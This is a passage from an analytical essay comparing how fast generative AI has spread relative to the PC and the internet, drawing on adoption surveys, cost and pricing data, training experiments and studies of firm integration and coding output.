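AI is ahead even in the bottom row, which deliberately favors the PC by counting from the PC's commercial breakthrough but from a research model for AI. If AI's true level of use at work is closer to August's 40.5 percent, which the PC reached in about 1991, the three multiples fall to roughly 2.7, 1.9 and 1.3. AI has therefore spread faster at work on any of these counts, but "three times as fast" is near the top of the range.

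No choice of launch dates is neutral. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that starting from 1977 would make the PC look slower, and say they picked their launch years partly by asking ChatGPT. In *After the ChatGPT Moment*, the research institute Epoch AI considers a more radical objection, that if the technology is defined as language models in general, it has been spreading for decades. Epoch AI replies that models from before about 2020 were far less useful, and that counting from GPT-3, released that year, adds only two years. The reply is fair, because PC adoption isn't usually counted from the first mainframe either.

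Barr's mistaken date of 1984 can't be defended in the same way. A quarter of workers already used a computer by then, and counting from 1984 would cut the PC's 12 years to nine.

It is less clear that AI has spread faster than the internet did. Esposito and Zhang report that 42 percent of workers used the internet at work in 2001, six years after it opened to commercial traffic. AI use at work has grown much faster than that if counted from the release of ChatGPT, but only about as fast if counted from the release of GPT-2.

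AI might also be spreading quickly only because technologies in general now spread faster. Epoch AI found that, among household technologies that eventually reached 70 percent of American homes, the time needed to get there fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. If that trend had continued to 2022, a new technology would have needed about ten and a half years to reach 30 percent. Epoch AI estimates that 30 percent of Americans were using ChatGPT every week after about two and a half years. The comparison is rough, because it compares people who use a website with households that bought a refrigerator or a television, but the difference is too large for the general trend to explain all of it.

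### What counted as a computer in 1984

The 1984 question was about "a computer", not specifically a personal computer. Krueger, who used the same survey to study wages, noted that it covered direct use of any computer with a keyboard, including minicomputers and mainframes. An airline clerk who booked seats at a mainframe terminal therefore counted as a user even if she had never used a PC.

The survey didn't record which kind of machine people used, so we can't subtract terminal users from the 25 percent. There may have been many of them, since banks, insurers and airlines ran their main systems on mainframes. PC use at work in 1984 was therefore lower than the survey figure, and AI's lead over the PC must be larger than its lead over computers of all kinds.

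The 1984 figure is also a poor measure of how far the PC spread in its first three years. Companies had been installing terminals since well before 1981, so some of that 25 percent reflects much older investment. Data on home use don't have this problem, because hardly anyone had a mainframe terminal at home.

### Home against work

If the price of equipment held the PC back, AI's lead over the PC should be largest at home. Employers bought the computers people used at work, but families had to buy their own, and a free chatbot on a phone spares them that cost.

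The figures fit this prediction. In the February 2025 version, AI led the PC by two percentage points at work and 29 points outside work. In the revised figures, the leads are about seven and 33 points.

The 1984 figure for computer use at work includes mainframe terminals, which weakens the result somewhat. If only 10 percent of workers used PCs and the other 15 percent used terminals, AI's lead over the PC at work would be 17 percentage points instead of two, still well below its 29-point lead outside work. AI use outside work was nearly seven times PC use at home. AI use at work would be the same multiple of PC use only if about 4 percent of workers had used PCs in 1984.

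The harder problem is that the PC was also less useful at home than at work. Offices had spreadsheets and word processors by 1984, while a family that bought a computer got games and perhaps a program for household accounts. A chatbot can help with a recipe, a rash or a child's homework. AI's lead over the PC would have been larger at home than at work even if PCs had been free, because families had so little use for them.

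Learning to use a PC was also harder at home. An employer could send a secretary on a course, and she could ask a colleague for help when the printer jammed, but a parent at home might have only a manual. If plain language made AI easy to use, that too would help home users most. The test can't separate the effect of cheap equipment from that of ease of use, because both would produce the same pattern.

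The 1984 figures suggest that price wasn't the only barrier to using a PC. About 8 percent of American households had a computer that year, but only 5 percent of working-age adults used one at home. Unless those households had unusually few adults, roughly a third of the adults who lived with a computer didn't use it, even though it was already paid for. They either saw no use for it or didn't know how to work it.

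Employers may also have held back AI use at work, which would shrink AI's lead there for reasons unrelated to the PC. A company that bought computers in 1984 wanted its staff to use them, whereas many companies in 2024 hadn't decided whether to allow chatbots. Bick and colleagues find that a firm's climate and policies play an important part in who uses AI. The survey questions also differ, because the PC question covered use "at home" while the AI question covers any use outside the job, including on a phone on the bus.

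The home and work figures are good evidence that a barrier that kept PCs out of homes doesn't keep AI out. Equipment cost is surely part of it, given how expensive an IBM PC was. The figures don't show how large a part, but most families didn't want even a cheap home computer such as the Commodore 64, which suggests that usefulness mattered at least as much.

### Who has been left behind

Comparing people by education is one way to look separately at how hard a technology is to learn. If plain language makes AI easier to use, people with little schooling should lag less than they did with earlier technologies. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* covers 16 European countries. The median gap in use between the most and least educated was 29 percentage points for AI in 2025, compared with 56 for the internet when it was at a similar level of use.

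Spain is a typical case. About 38 percent of Spaniards used generative AI in 2025, and about 37 percent had used the internet in 2003. In 2003, 71 percent of highly educated Spaniards used the internet, compared with 15 percent of those with the least education. For generative AI in 2025, the figures were 51 and 20 percent.

The matched years run from 2003 to 2010, eight to 15 years after the internet opened to commerce, whereas AI took about three years from ChatGPT's launch to reach the same point. This comparison overstates AI's advantage in Europe as a whole, because the study had to leave out countries such as Germany, France and Sweden, where the internet was already too widespread when the data began. The remaining countries are mostly ones that adopted the internet late.

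The education gap appears narrower for AI, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The least-educated group includes teenagers who haven't finished school, and they are keen users of AI. In Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, the least-educated group used AI more than the population as a whole. When the study matched countries in ways that accounted for their populations' education levels, AI kept its advantage, but it shrank from about 28 points to 10 or 11, and the comparison covered only seven or eight countries.

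American workplaces show no such narrowing compared with the PC. About 18 percent of workers without a degree used AI for their jobs in late 2024, and about 20 percent had used a computer in 1984. For workers with a bachelor's degree, the figures were 36 and 42 percent. The two results needn't conflict, because the European survey covers any use of AI, including by students and pensioners. Use at work depends on what the job involves and what the employer allows, even for people who find AI easy to use.

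### What businesses report

The Census Bureau also surveys businesses. In September 2023 it began asking whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and 3.7 percent said yes. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) notes that the share had reached about 10 percent by late 2025, when the bureau started asking about AI in any business function. On that broader question, the figure jumped to 17 or 18 percent. Esposito and Zhang report that it had risen to 24 percent by October 2026.

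So the new wording added about as much to measured adoption as the next year's growth did. A chart that joins the two series shows a false surge in late 2025, although adoption did grow under both wordings. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that adoption under the old wording rose 68 percent in the year to September 2025.

Other measures of AI use in business are far higher. Allen's note for the Federal Reserve compares the Census Bureau's figure of 18 percent of firms using AI at the end of 2025 with the Real-Time Population Survey's figure of 41 percent of workers. It also cites a survey of executives which implies that 78 percent of the labour force works at a firm that has adopted AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI.

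TechInformed lists Allen's reasons why the survey estimates differ. They include the unit each survey counts, how its questions are worded, how much use respondents consider worth mentioning, and their wish to look modern. Employees may also use AI without telling whoever fills in the company's survey.

The Census Bureau's figure gives every firm equal weight regardless of size, so it can be much lower than one weighted by employment. For example, an economy might have 90 firms of five people and ten firms of 500. If ten of the small firms and eight of the large ones use AI, only 18 percent of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 74 percent of the workers.

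Payment records measure AI adoption without relying on survey answers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. The data come from Ramp, which issues corporate cards, and Epoch AI warns that Ramp's customers may be unusually early adopters.

None of this evidence can be compared directly with PC adoption. Esposito and Zhang observe that the 24 percent of firms using AI is close to the 25 percent of workers who used a computer in 1984. But a firm counts as an adopter even if only one department uses AI, so 24 percent of firms could mean that a much smaller share of workers use it, or a larger share if the adopters are mostly big firms.

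### How often people use it

In the third quarter of 2025, 45 percent of employees surveyed by Gallup used AI at work at least a few times a year, 23 percent at least a few times a week and 10 percent every day, according to HR Grapevine's *Gallup report sees uneven growth in workplace AI use* (2025). By February 2026, those figures had risen to 50, 28 and 13 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

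Daily use is therefore growing proportionally faster than overall use, though from a low base. About three-quarters of the people Gallup counts as users still don't use AI every day. Gallup counts even someone who asks a chatbot for help with a few letters a year, which is one reason its total is higher than that of Bick and colleagues.

Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports a steeper rise among all adults, with the share using AI on at least six days a week going from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. These figures cover use for any purpose, and two polls five months apart are weak evidence of a trend. Still, together with Gallup's figures, they suggest that people who tried AI are becoming regular users, which has to happen for AI's early lead to last.

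Nobody can make the same comparison for the PC, because the 1984 survey didn't record how often people used their computers, but it's possible to calculate how much use would have matched AI's. The *GenAI Adoption Tracker* estimates that workers spent 5.3 percent of all working hours using AI in August 2026, down from 6.3 percent in May (Nordqvist 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). If a quarter of workers used a computer in 1984, they would have had to spend about 21 percent of their working time on it to match August's figure, or an hour and 40 minutes of an eight-hour day.

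Many secretaries, programmers and reservation clerks must have spent longer than that at a keyboard. More people use AI at work than used computers at work in 1984, but they may well spend less of the working day on it than computer users did then.

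## Does AI really need no new equipment and little money?

People who expect AI to spread faster than the PC did are right that most potential users in rich countries already own a suitable phone or laptop. AI also costs almost nothing to start using. But the expensive equipment is in data centres, and its owners have to recover the cost from somebody. When a business pays by the amount of computation, every extra task adds to the bill, whereas an office that bought a PC in 1984 paid the same for it whether a clerk used it for ten minutes a day or eight hours.

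### The computers behind the chatbot

When someone asks a chatbot a question, the phone or laptop only sends the text and displays the answer. The model runs in a data centre, on specialised chips that many users share. This setup is closer to the mainframe terminals that airline clerks used in 1984 than to the PC, which did its own computing.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are paying for much of the construction. Rugaber (2026), in *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers*, put their combined 2026 investment at $720 billion, most of it for data centres. By October their plans had grown to as much as $740 billion, with about $220 billion from Amazon, up to $205 billion from Alphabet, about $170 billion from Microsoft and up to $145 billion from Meta, according to Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree". The four spent about $410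 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

These totals are only a rough guide to investment in AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out that the totals include equipment for other purposes but can miss data centres that the companies lease. Investment is clearly rising, though. Carollo and colleagues find that American investment in data centre buildings, and in the chips and other equipment inside them, has climbed sharply.

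### Dearer memory, dearer laptops

All this construction has made some components scarce. Soto and colleagues show that computing on leading AI chips has become much cheaper, but large models also need fast memory. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main kind of working memory in computers and phones. Economists at JPMorgan Chase, whom Rugaber cites, estimated that some memory chips would rise in price by as much as 400 percent between 2024 and the end of 2026.

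O'Trakoun (2026) reports in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* that American makers of chips and other electronic components charged 26 percent more in April 2026 than a year earlier, the steepest rise in records going back to 1984. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI-linked price rises, including those for software, have been large enough to raise headline inflation.

The devices people use to open a chatbot have also become more expensive. In June 2026 Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 percent, and one MacBook went from $1,699 to $1,999. The market research firm IDC found that the average PC price rose about 20 percent over the first three quarters of 2026, according to the Chinese news report *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (凤凰网, 2026). IDC also expects the average phone price to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027. Gangwar (2026), in *New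 report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, adds that IDC blames mainly demand from AI data centres and expects no relief before the second half of 2028.

*Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that manufacturers are also dropping their cheapest machines, so the averages overstate the price increase for any one model. Even so, buyers in 2026 paid more for the same MacBook, whereas buyers in the 1980s got better machines for the same money.

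Higher device prices needn't slow AI adoption much among people who already have a device. A five-year-old phone works well for using a chatbot because the phone does little of the computing, so its owner can put off replacing it. Higher prices matter more to people who have yet to buy a device.

### Renting instead of buying

AI runs on equipment in a data centre, so anyone with a phone or laptop has no new equipment to buy, and an office can cancel a subscription after a month. In the adoption condition, the supplier's equipment costs are part of *S* rather than *E*, if they appear at all.

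Most consumer AI tools were still free or nearly free in 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year in value from them beyond what they pay.

AI users who share equipment also compete for it. A PC owner never had to stop work because too many other people were using theirs. OpenAI had lifted the five-hour usage limits on its agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, but restored them for Plus subscribers on 25 August 2026. *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company wanted to manage its computing capacity, and that subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan kept working without the limits. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes how quickly some Plus users were using up a new allowance.

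So AI use is rationed, but mainly for people who use agents on cheaper plans. The limits would hardly affect someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. That could change if agents and chat share one limit. OpenAI has been merging the limits for ChatGPT and Codex, according to TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*.

It is harder to establish whether today's prices cover the suppliers' costs. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison calculated that he was using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from both Anthropic and OpenAI, while paying each company $100 a month. Willison (2026) calls these plans subsidised and notes that large companies can no longer buy them. But he valued his tokens at list price, which may be far above what they cost to produce, and many other subscribers presumably use much less than they pay for.

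A rough calculation suggests why investors might still worry. Suppose data centres last five years and a billion people use them. One year's investment of $740 billion then comes to about $150 per user a year for five years, before electricity and staff. If the companies keep investing at that rate, the yearly cost rises to $740 per user after five years. That would still be much less than the yearly cost of an office PC in the early 1980s, but about three times the price of a $20-a-month subscription. Some of the investment pays for things other than AI, and business customers will cover a good part of the rest. Even so, chat may not stay this cheap on the present terms. Suppliers may bring in advertising, charge businesses more or build less.

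### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

AI companies increasingly charge businesses by the token. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, reports that Anthropic has replaced a flat fee with charges based on use, and quotes Sam Altman's hope that people will buy intelligence "on a meter". A simple formula gives the bill:

yearly bill = tasks × tokens per task × price per token

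A business can find chat trivially cheap and agents expensive at the same price per token, because agents can use far more tokens. To use invented token counts, a question to a chatbot might take 2,000 tokens, while an agent fixing a fault in a program might take 5 million, because it reads the files, tries a change, runs the tests and tries again. At $0.68 per million tokens, the question costs about a seventh of a cent and the repair costs $3.40. An employee who does ten of either on each of 230 working days would spend about $3 a year on questions or $7,820 on repairs.

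That price has fallen fast. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 by October 2024. The average price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. This later drop reflects both price cuts and customers switching to cheaper models, so it overstates how much cheaper any one model became.

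Businesses are spending more on AI even though tokens have become cheaper. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that the average business on its platform spent 13 times as much on tokens in January 2026 as a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen more than 90 percent since 2023. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, explained that companies run more agents when tokens get cheaper. The research firm Gartner forecasts that by 2030 inference on advanced models will cost suppliers 90 percent less than in 2025. It expects businesses' costs to fall less than that, because agents use far more tokens per task and suppliers will keep part of the savings.

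An AI bill can rise even as the price of a given result falls. The OECD working paper *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* finds that quality-adjusted AI prices have been falling, and Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. The most useful figure would be the cost of a finished job, since a better model may cost more per token but use fewer tokens. Soto and colleagues chose not to publish even a series of token prices, because the prices in large contracts are mostly secret.

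### Bills that surprised their payers

The best-known case in 2026 was Uber, which spent its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months. It had encouraged heavy use by ranking teams on an internal leaderboard. Willison thinks the overrun was unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could tell how popular coding agents would become. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026).

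Smaller firms had smaller unexpected bills. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Branden Jenkins, head of the software company Maxio, discovered that an agent had wasted $1,000 of tokens over a weekend. At the other extreme, Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, said the cost of his team's computing was "far beyond the costs of the employees". Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, quotes him as an example of runaway spending, but Catanzaro leads research on deep learning, which needs a great deal of computing whether people or AI agents write the code.

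In *TokenBudgeting*, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) argue that such stories give the wrong impression. They spoke to more than 50 business customers for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue, and blamed the worst excesses on bad incentives. At Meta, a dashboard ranked the heaviest users, and some employees left agents running for hours just to climb the ranking. One employee used roughly 280 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost over $300,000 at the average price businesses on Ramp paid in March.

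Most of the companies interviewed had capped employees' spending on AI. A large pharmaceutical company allowed $500 per employee a month, and Stripe and Workday about $2,000. At an aerospace manufacturer with a cap of $250, some heavy users ran out in four days. But at many companies, most employees spent far less than the limit.

Payment records show the same lopsided pattern. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) found that the top 1 percent of firms spent $7,449 per employee a month on AI, the top 10 percent spent $611 and the median firm spent $11.38. Ramp's customers are keener on technology than most businesses, so the typical American firm probably spends even less. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which executives expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee over the year, but more than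 half of the firms expected to spend no more than $200, even counting hardware, training and technical support.

The typical firm, then, isn't using AI lightly for lack of money. It spends $11 a month on AI for an employee who costs it thousands, and it could easily afford more if it knew what to do with it. Price matters more among the heaviest users. Appel and colleagues found in 2025 that business customers weren't very sensitive to price and that the tasks they automated most often tended to be the more expensive ones. But by the summer of 2026, firms on Ramp were making cheaper models the default, and the share of tokens going to the most advanced models fell from 53 percent in August to 45 percent in September.

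### What a worker's PC and a worker's AI cost

The table compares yearly costs per worker in today's dollars. The PC figure assumes that IBM's $3,000 system of 1981 was kept for four years. The spreadsheet is Lotus 1-2-3, which sold for $495 in 1983. The subscription is OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus at its launch price of $20 a month. The average cost of a coding agent comes from Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by Huang and colleagues.

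| | How the cost arises | Cost per worker per year |
|---|---|---|
| IBM PC | About $11,000 over four years | About $2,700 |
| IBM PC with a spreadsheet program | The same, plus about $1,700 over four years | About $3,100 |
| Free chatbot | | $0 |
| Chat subscription | $20 a month | $240 |
| Coding agent, average developer | $150–250 a month | $1,800–3,000 |
| Coding agent, at Uber's limit for one tool | $1,500 a month | $18,000 |
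| Coding agents, at Uber's limit for two tools | $3,000 a month | $36,000 |

A chat subscription costs less than a tenth of what the PC did. Even if the office had kept the PC for six years instead of four, bringing its cost to $1,800 a year, the subscription would be far cheaper. But an average developer's coding agent costs about as much as an IBM PC, and for a developer who reaches Uber's limit for two tools, the tools cost as much as 13 PCs.

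Ramp's top 1 percent of firms spend even more, about $86,000 per employee a year based on August's figures. But their spending is a poor guide to what a worker's tools cost. Huang and colleagues say many of the biggest spenders are AI companies that build their own products on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so some of their token spending goes into the products they sell rather than tools for their workers.

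Heavy use of agents at 2026 prices suits expensive staff much better than ordinary offices, unless the agents replace a good part of the work. Willison calculates that Uber's limit for two tools is about 11 percent of the $330,000 a year that its median software engineer in the United States receives in pay and shares. The same allowance for an insurer's claims clerk on $50,000 would equal 72 percent of her salary. By comparison, a PC that cost $750 a year in 1981 dollars equaled about 6 percent of the salary of a clerk on $12,000.

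AI agents are also priced differently from the PC. An office in 1984 had to spend a lot to adopt PCs but could then use them more at no extra cost, whereas agents cost little to adopt and more as they do more work. This pricing encourages many firms to try AI and gives them a reason to monitor their spending once they rely on it. A firm that regrets adopting agents can also limit its losses, because it can stop paying for them the same day.

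### People without a device

"Existing devices" fits the United States, where about nine in ten adults own a smartphone, according to the Pew Research Center, but it doesn't fit the whole world. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated in *Facts and Figures 2025* that 6 billion people used the internet and 2.2 billion didn't. In high-income countries 94 percent of people were online, compared with 23 percent in low-income countries.

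Most people who are offline could get a mobile signal. The GSMA, an association of mobile phone operators, reported in 2025 that about 300 million people lived beyond the reach of mobile internet. Another 3.1 billion lived within reach but didn't use it, though some of them went online in other ways. The price of a phone is one reason. The GSMA found that in low- and middle-income countries, the cheapest internet-enabled phone cost about 16 percent of average monthly income, and about 48 percent for the poorest fifth of people.

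AI use is also higher in richer countries. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with average use scores 1. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Access to devices can't explain all of this gap, because India has hundreds of millions of internet users. Incomes, languages, types of jobs and the popularity of other chatbots must also matter. The figures cover only Claude.

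The cost of equipment is a barrier for people who have yet to buy a smartphone, much as it was for American families considering a computer in the 1980s, and that cost is now rising. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, because the memory that would have gone into them is going to data centres.

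## Does plain language remove the need for training and new software?

American workers who do the same work differ in how likely they are to use AI. If typing a request were the only skill it required, they should be about equally likely to use it. The difference alone doesn't prove that the non-users need training, because an employer's ban or a lack of interest would produce the same survey answers.

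### Same work, different habits

In four rounds of their survey between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their tasks they used AI for. Each worker typed in their occupation and saw its ten most important tasks, drawn from a government database. Workers ticked the tasks they did, 4.7 on average, and then the ones they regularly used AI for.

More than 80 percent of occupations had at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 percent had at least half. Use was lower for individual tasks, exceeding 50 percent for fewer than 3 percent of them. The highest rate was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information. Few tasks seem better suited to a chatbot, yet about two in five workers who did this one didn't use AI for it.

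The task somebody was doing explained about 11 percent of the variation in whether they used AI for it. Adding education, race, sex and age raised that to 13 percent. When the economists instead added a separate term for each person, to capture whatever makes someone use AI more or less across all their tasks, the figure rose to 44 percent. Some people use AI for much of their work while others with the same tasks hardly use it, and demographics do little to predict who will. Besides any differences in skill, the personal term includes the effects of the person's employer, manager and opinion of AI.

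Clerical workers are the most puzzling group. Bick and colleagues predicted how many people in each occupation would use AI, based on another team's ratings of which tasks language models could speed up.

| Occupation | Predicted to use AI | Actually used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Insurance claims clerks | 61% | 34% |
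| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |

The rates for small occupations may rest on as few as 20 answers, but low use shows up across several clerical jobs. Secretaries, by contrast, took up the PC early. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may lack related technical skills or have little incentive to experiment. They also point to standardised procedures, compliance rules and confidential data. A medical secretary who types all day doesn't need training to type a request, but her clinic may forbid her to paste a patient's details into a chatbot, whereas a chief executive doesn't need anyone's permission to use one.

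### Do people learn by using it?

Bick and colleagues then looked for signs of learning. In their model, a worker uses AI for a task when

gain > barrier for the task + barrier for the person − *θ* × experience

give or take some chance variation. The letter *θ* stands for how much experience with AI lowers the personal barrier. If plain language had abolished learning, *θ* would be zero.

They ran three tests, which all suggest that it isn't. In the first, people who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation. Keen people start earlier, which could explain that gap, so the second test relied on the mix of tasks in a person's job. A person has more reason to start using AI if their other tasks are ones that most people use it for. A ten-point rise in AI use across those other tasks went with a rise of five to seven points for the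 task in question. In the third test, people whose task mix led them to use AI at work were about 50 percentage points more likely to use it outside work too.

The second result has a more ordinary explanation. A firm that buys a licence so that an analyst can clean data also gives her AI for writing memos, whether or not she has learned anything. Licences explain use at home less easily, since anyone can open a free account. But these tests compare people only within broad occupational groups, and those in data-heavy jobs may like technology more. When the economists tried finer groups, too little variation remained for a reliable answer.

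I find it plausible

 that people learn by using AI, but if learning were the main obstacle, six months of practice should add more than half a task.

### What Danish workers said held them back

*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reports survey responses from 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where ChatGPT looked useful, collected around the end of 2023. The workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time needed for about a third of their tasks. But only about 23 percent of those who thought it could halve the time for a given task planned to use it in the following two weeks. The main reasons workers gave were employers' restrictions and a need for training. Only 10 percent cited a fear of being replaced, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Humlum works.

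In an experiment within the survey, Humlum and Vestergaard told randomly chosen workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them. Those workers raised their own estimates, but a follow-up survey found them no more likely to use it. Raising people's estimates of *B* in the adoption condition did not increase use, which suggests that the obstacle was on the cost side.

Rules and training don't fully explain differences in AI use. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work, and a gap remained even between colleagues in the same workplace with similar tasks, who presumably face the same rules. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 595 business students that offers one explanation. Female students were more likely to regard using AI as cheating and less likely to persist when the first attempt failed. Once the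 researchers accounted for such attitudes, the gap between the sexes disappeared.

People may also say they need training because it sounds better than saying they can't be bothered, and many employers have relaxed their rules since 2023. But *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) found in a November 2025 survey that a sizeable share of American workers still considered training important.

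### Ten minutes of training

In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) tested whether training matters by comparing three groups of law students, 164 in all, who had to spot the legal issues in an exam question. One group had no AI, another could use a language model if they wished, and a third had the same choice plus about ten minutes of training.

Training raised the share of students who used the model from 26 to 41 percent. The trained group also scored 0.27 grade points higher than the untrained group, about a third of a letter grade. Students who had the model without training did no better than those who had no model, and they wrote shorter answers.

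Both sides can use this result. Access alone wasn't enough, even for law students, who are good with words. But the missing training took only ten minutes, far less time than people needed to learn WordPerfect. Even so, 59 percent of the trained students still didn't use the model, so much of their reluctance had some other cause. With 164 students the estimates are rough, and an exam gives people little time to experiment.

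Training appears to have a larger effect in surveys. In one by the London School of Economics and the consultancy Protiviti, reported by HR Dive, 93 percent of employees with AI training used AI at work, against 57 percent of those without. That 36-point gap is more than twice the 15 points in the experiment. The settings differ, but the gap is probably larger partly because employees who are keen on AI sign up for courses and employers who are keen on it provide them.

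Larger experiments have randomised access instead of training. Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant to some of the more than 6,000 workers it studied at 56 firms, inside the email, document and meeting programs they already used. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that nearly 40 percent of those who received it used it regularly. Most did not, even though their employers had approved it, which counts against the idea that AI needs no new habits when it is built into familiar programs. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues found that those who used it mainly changed what they could change alone, such as how they handled email, and not what they had to coordinate with colleagues.

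According to Imas, Copilot use in one of Microsoft's own divisions similarly jumped when the tool arrived, then collapsed because employees had no protected time to learn and experiment. It recovered after managers stepped in. A trial at a large European bank should show how much managers can achieve. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) describes a plan to randomly assign about 10,000 employees to four groups, which get training, encouraging emails, both or neither.

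People may need to learn which problems to ask AI about more than how to word a request. Imas describes an experiment in which 640 small-business owners in Kenya could consult an AI adviser over WhatsApp about anything they liked. On average, it made no difference to their businesses. But the owners who had been doing well raised their revenue by more than 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly ended up about 8 percent worse off. Both groups got similar advice, but the weaker owners had asked about harder and vaguer problems, where advice was less useful to them. Plain language let all the owners use the adviser, but it didn't help them choose which problems to ask about.

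The learning cost, *L*, therefore looks much smaller for AI than it was for the PC, at least for simple uses, but it isn't zero. Employers can lower it cheaply. Many of the people who say they lack training also lack permission to use AI.

### What a firm has to build around the model

A chatbot is finished software for someone who wants a letter drafted, but it is closer to a component for an insurer that wants an agent to read each new claim, check it against the policy and propose a payment.

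An AI agent handling an insurance claim needs the policy, the customer's earlier claims and the surveyor's notes, which may be stored in three systems under two customer numbers. Somebody has to match these records and decide which to trust when they conflict. The insurer also has to set the agent's permissions so that it doesn't show a motor-claims clerk the medical file from an injury claim, and decide how large a payment it may approve on its own. The agent must also connect to the program that issues payments, which may be decades old and designed for people at a keyboard.

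Finally, the insurer would need to test the agent. It might collect 500 old claims with decisions that its best staff agree on, run the agent on all of them and study the mistakes. Automatic improvement is one of AI's advantages over the PC, but a firm that has built a process around one model's behaviour would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

Some of the work of connecting AI to a company's software is getting easier. In late 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to data and programs, and OpenAI later adopted it. A maker of accounting software can now write one connector for many AI products. Companies still have to decide what the agent may see and determine which customer number is right.

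*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57 percent of American firms that use AI used it in three or fewer business functions. This is partly because many small firms have only a few functions.

### Engineers who come with the product

AI companies send engineers to large customers to do this work. They are usually called *forward-deployed engineers*, a role that the data-analysis company Palantir made popular and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have hired for. They work alongside the customer's staff, look for a process worth changing, connect the model to the customer's systems and build the tests.

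OpenAI's work with John Deere suggests that large firms still need help installing AI. In this respect, AI is closer to the mainframe than to personal computer software such as Lotus 1-2-3, which didn't come with an engineer. Until 1969, IBM included the help of its systems engineers in the price of its computers, because customers couldn't have got much out of the machines without it.

Customers may not always need these engineers. The engineers may be finding out what to put in the next version, so that the tenth insurer can buy what the first insurer needed a team to build. They may also be partly a way to win contracts. One way to find out would be to measure how much less work each new customer in the same industry takes. If the tenth insurer needs a tenth of the effort, the engineers were filling a gap in the software. If it needs nearly as much as the first, they are doing co-invention,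 which Bresnahan and Greenstein's mainframe sites suggest can be slow. AI companies must know the answer, but they have little reason to publish it.

### Can AI write the missing software itself?

One objection is that AI can now write the connectors, tests and small programs that a firm lacks. AI does write a lot of code. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), AI's share of code changes rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent in little more than a year. But that share doesn't measure how much sooner firms get working software.

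Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180 percent more *commits* (saved sets of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects. But they made only 30 percent more *releases* (packaged versions that other people can install).

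Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which software passes through six stages, from lines of code to releases, and each stage needs some human effort. With the values that best fit their data on autocomplete, the rise in output at any stage is

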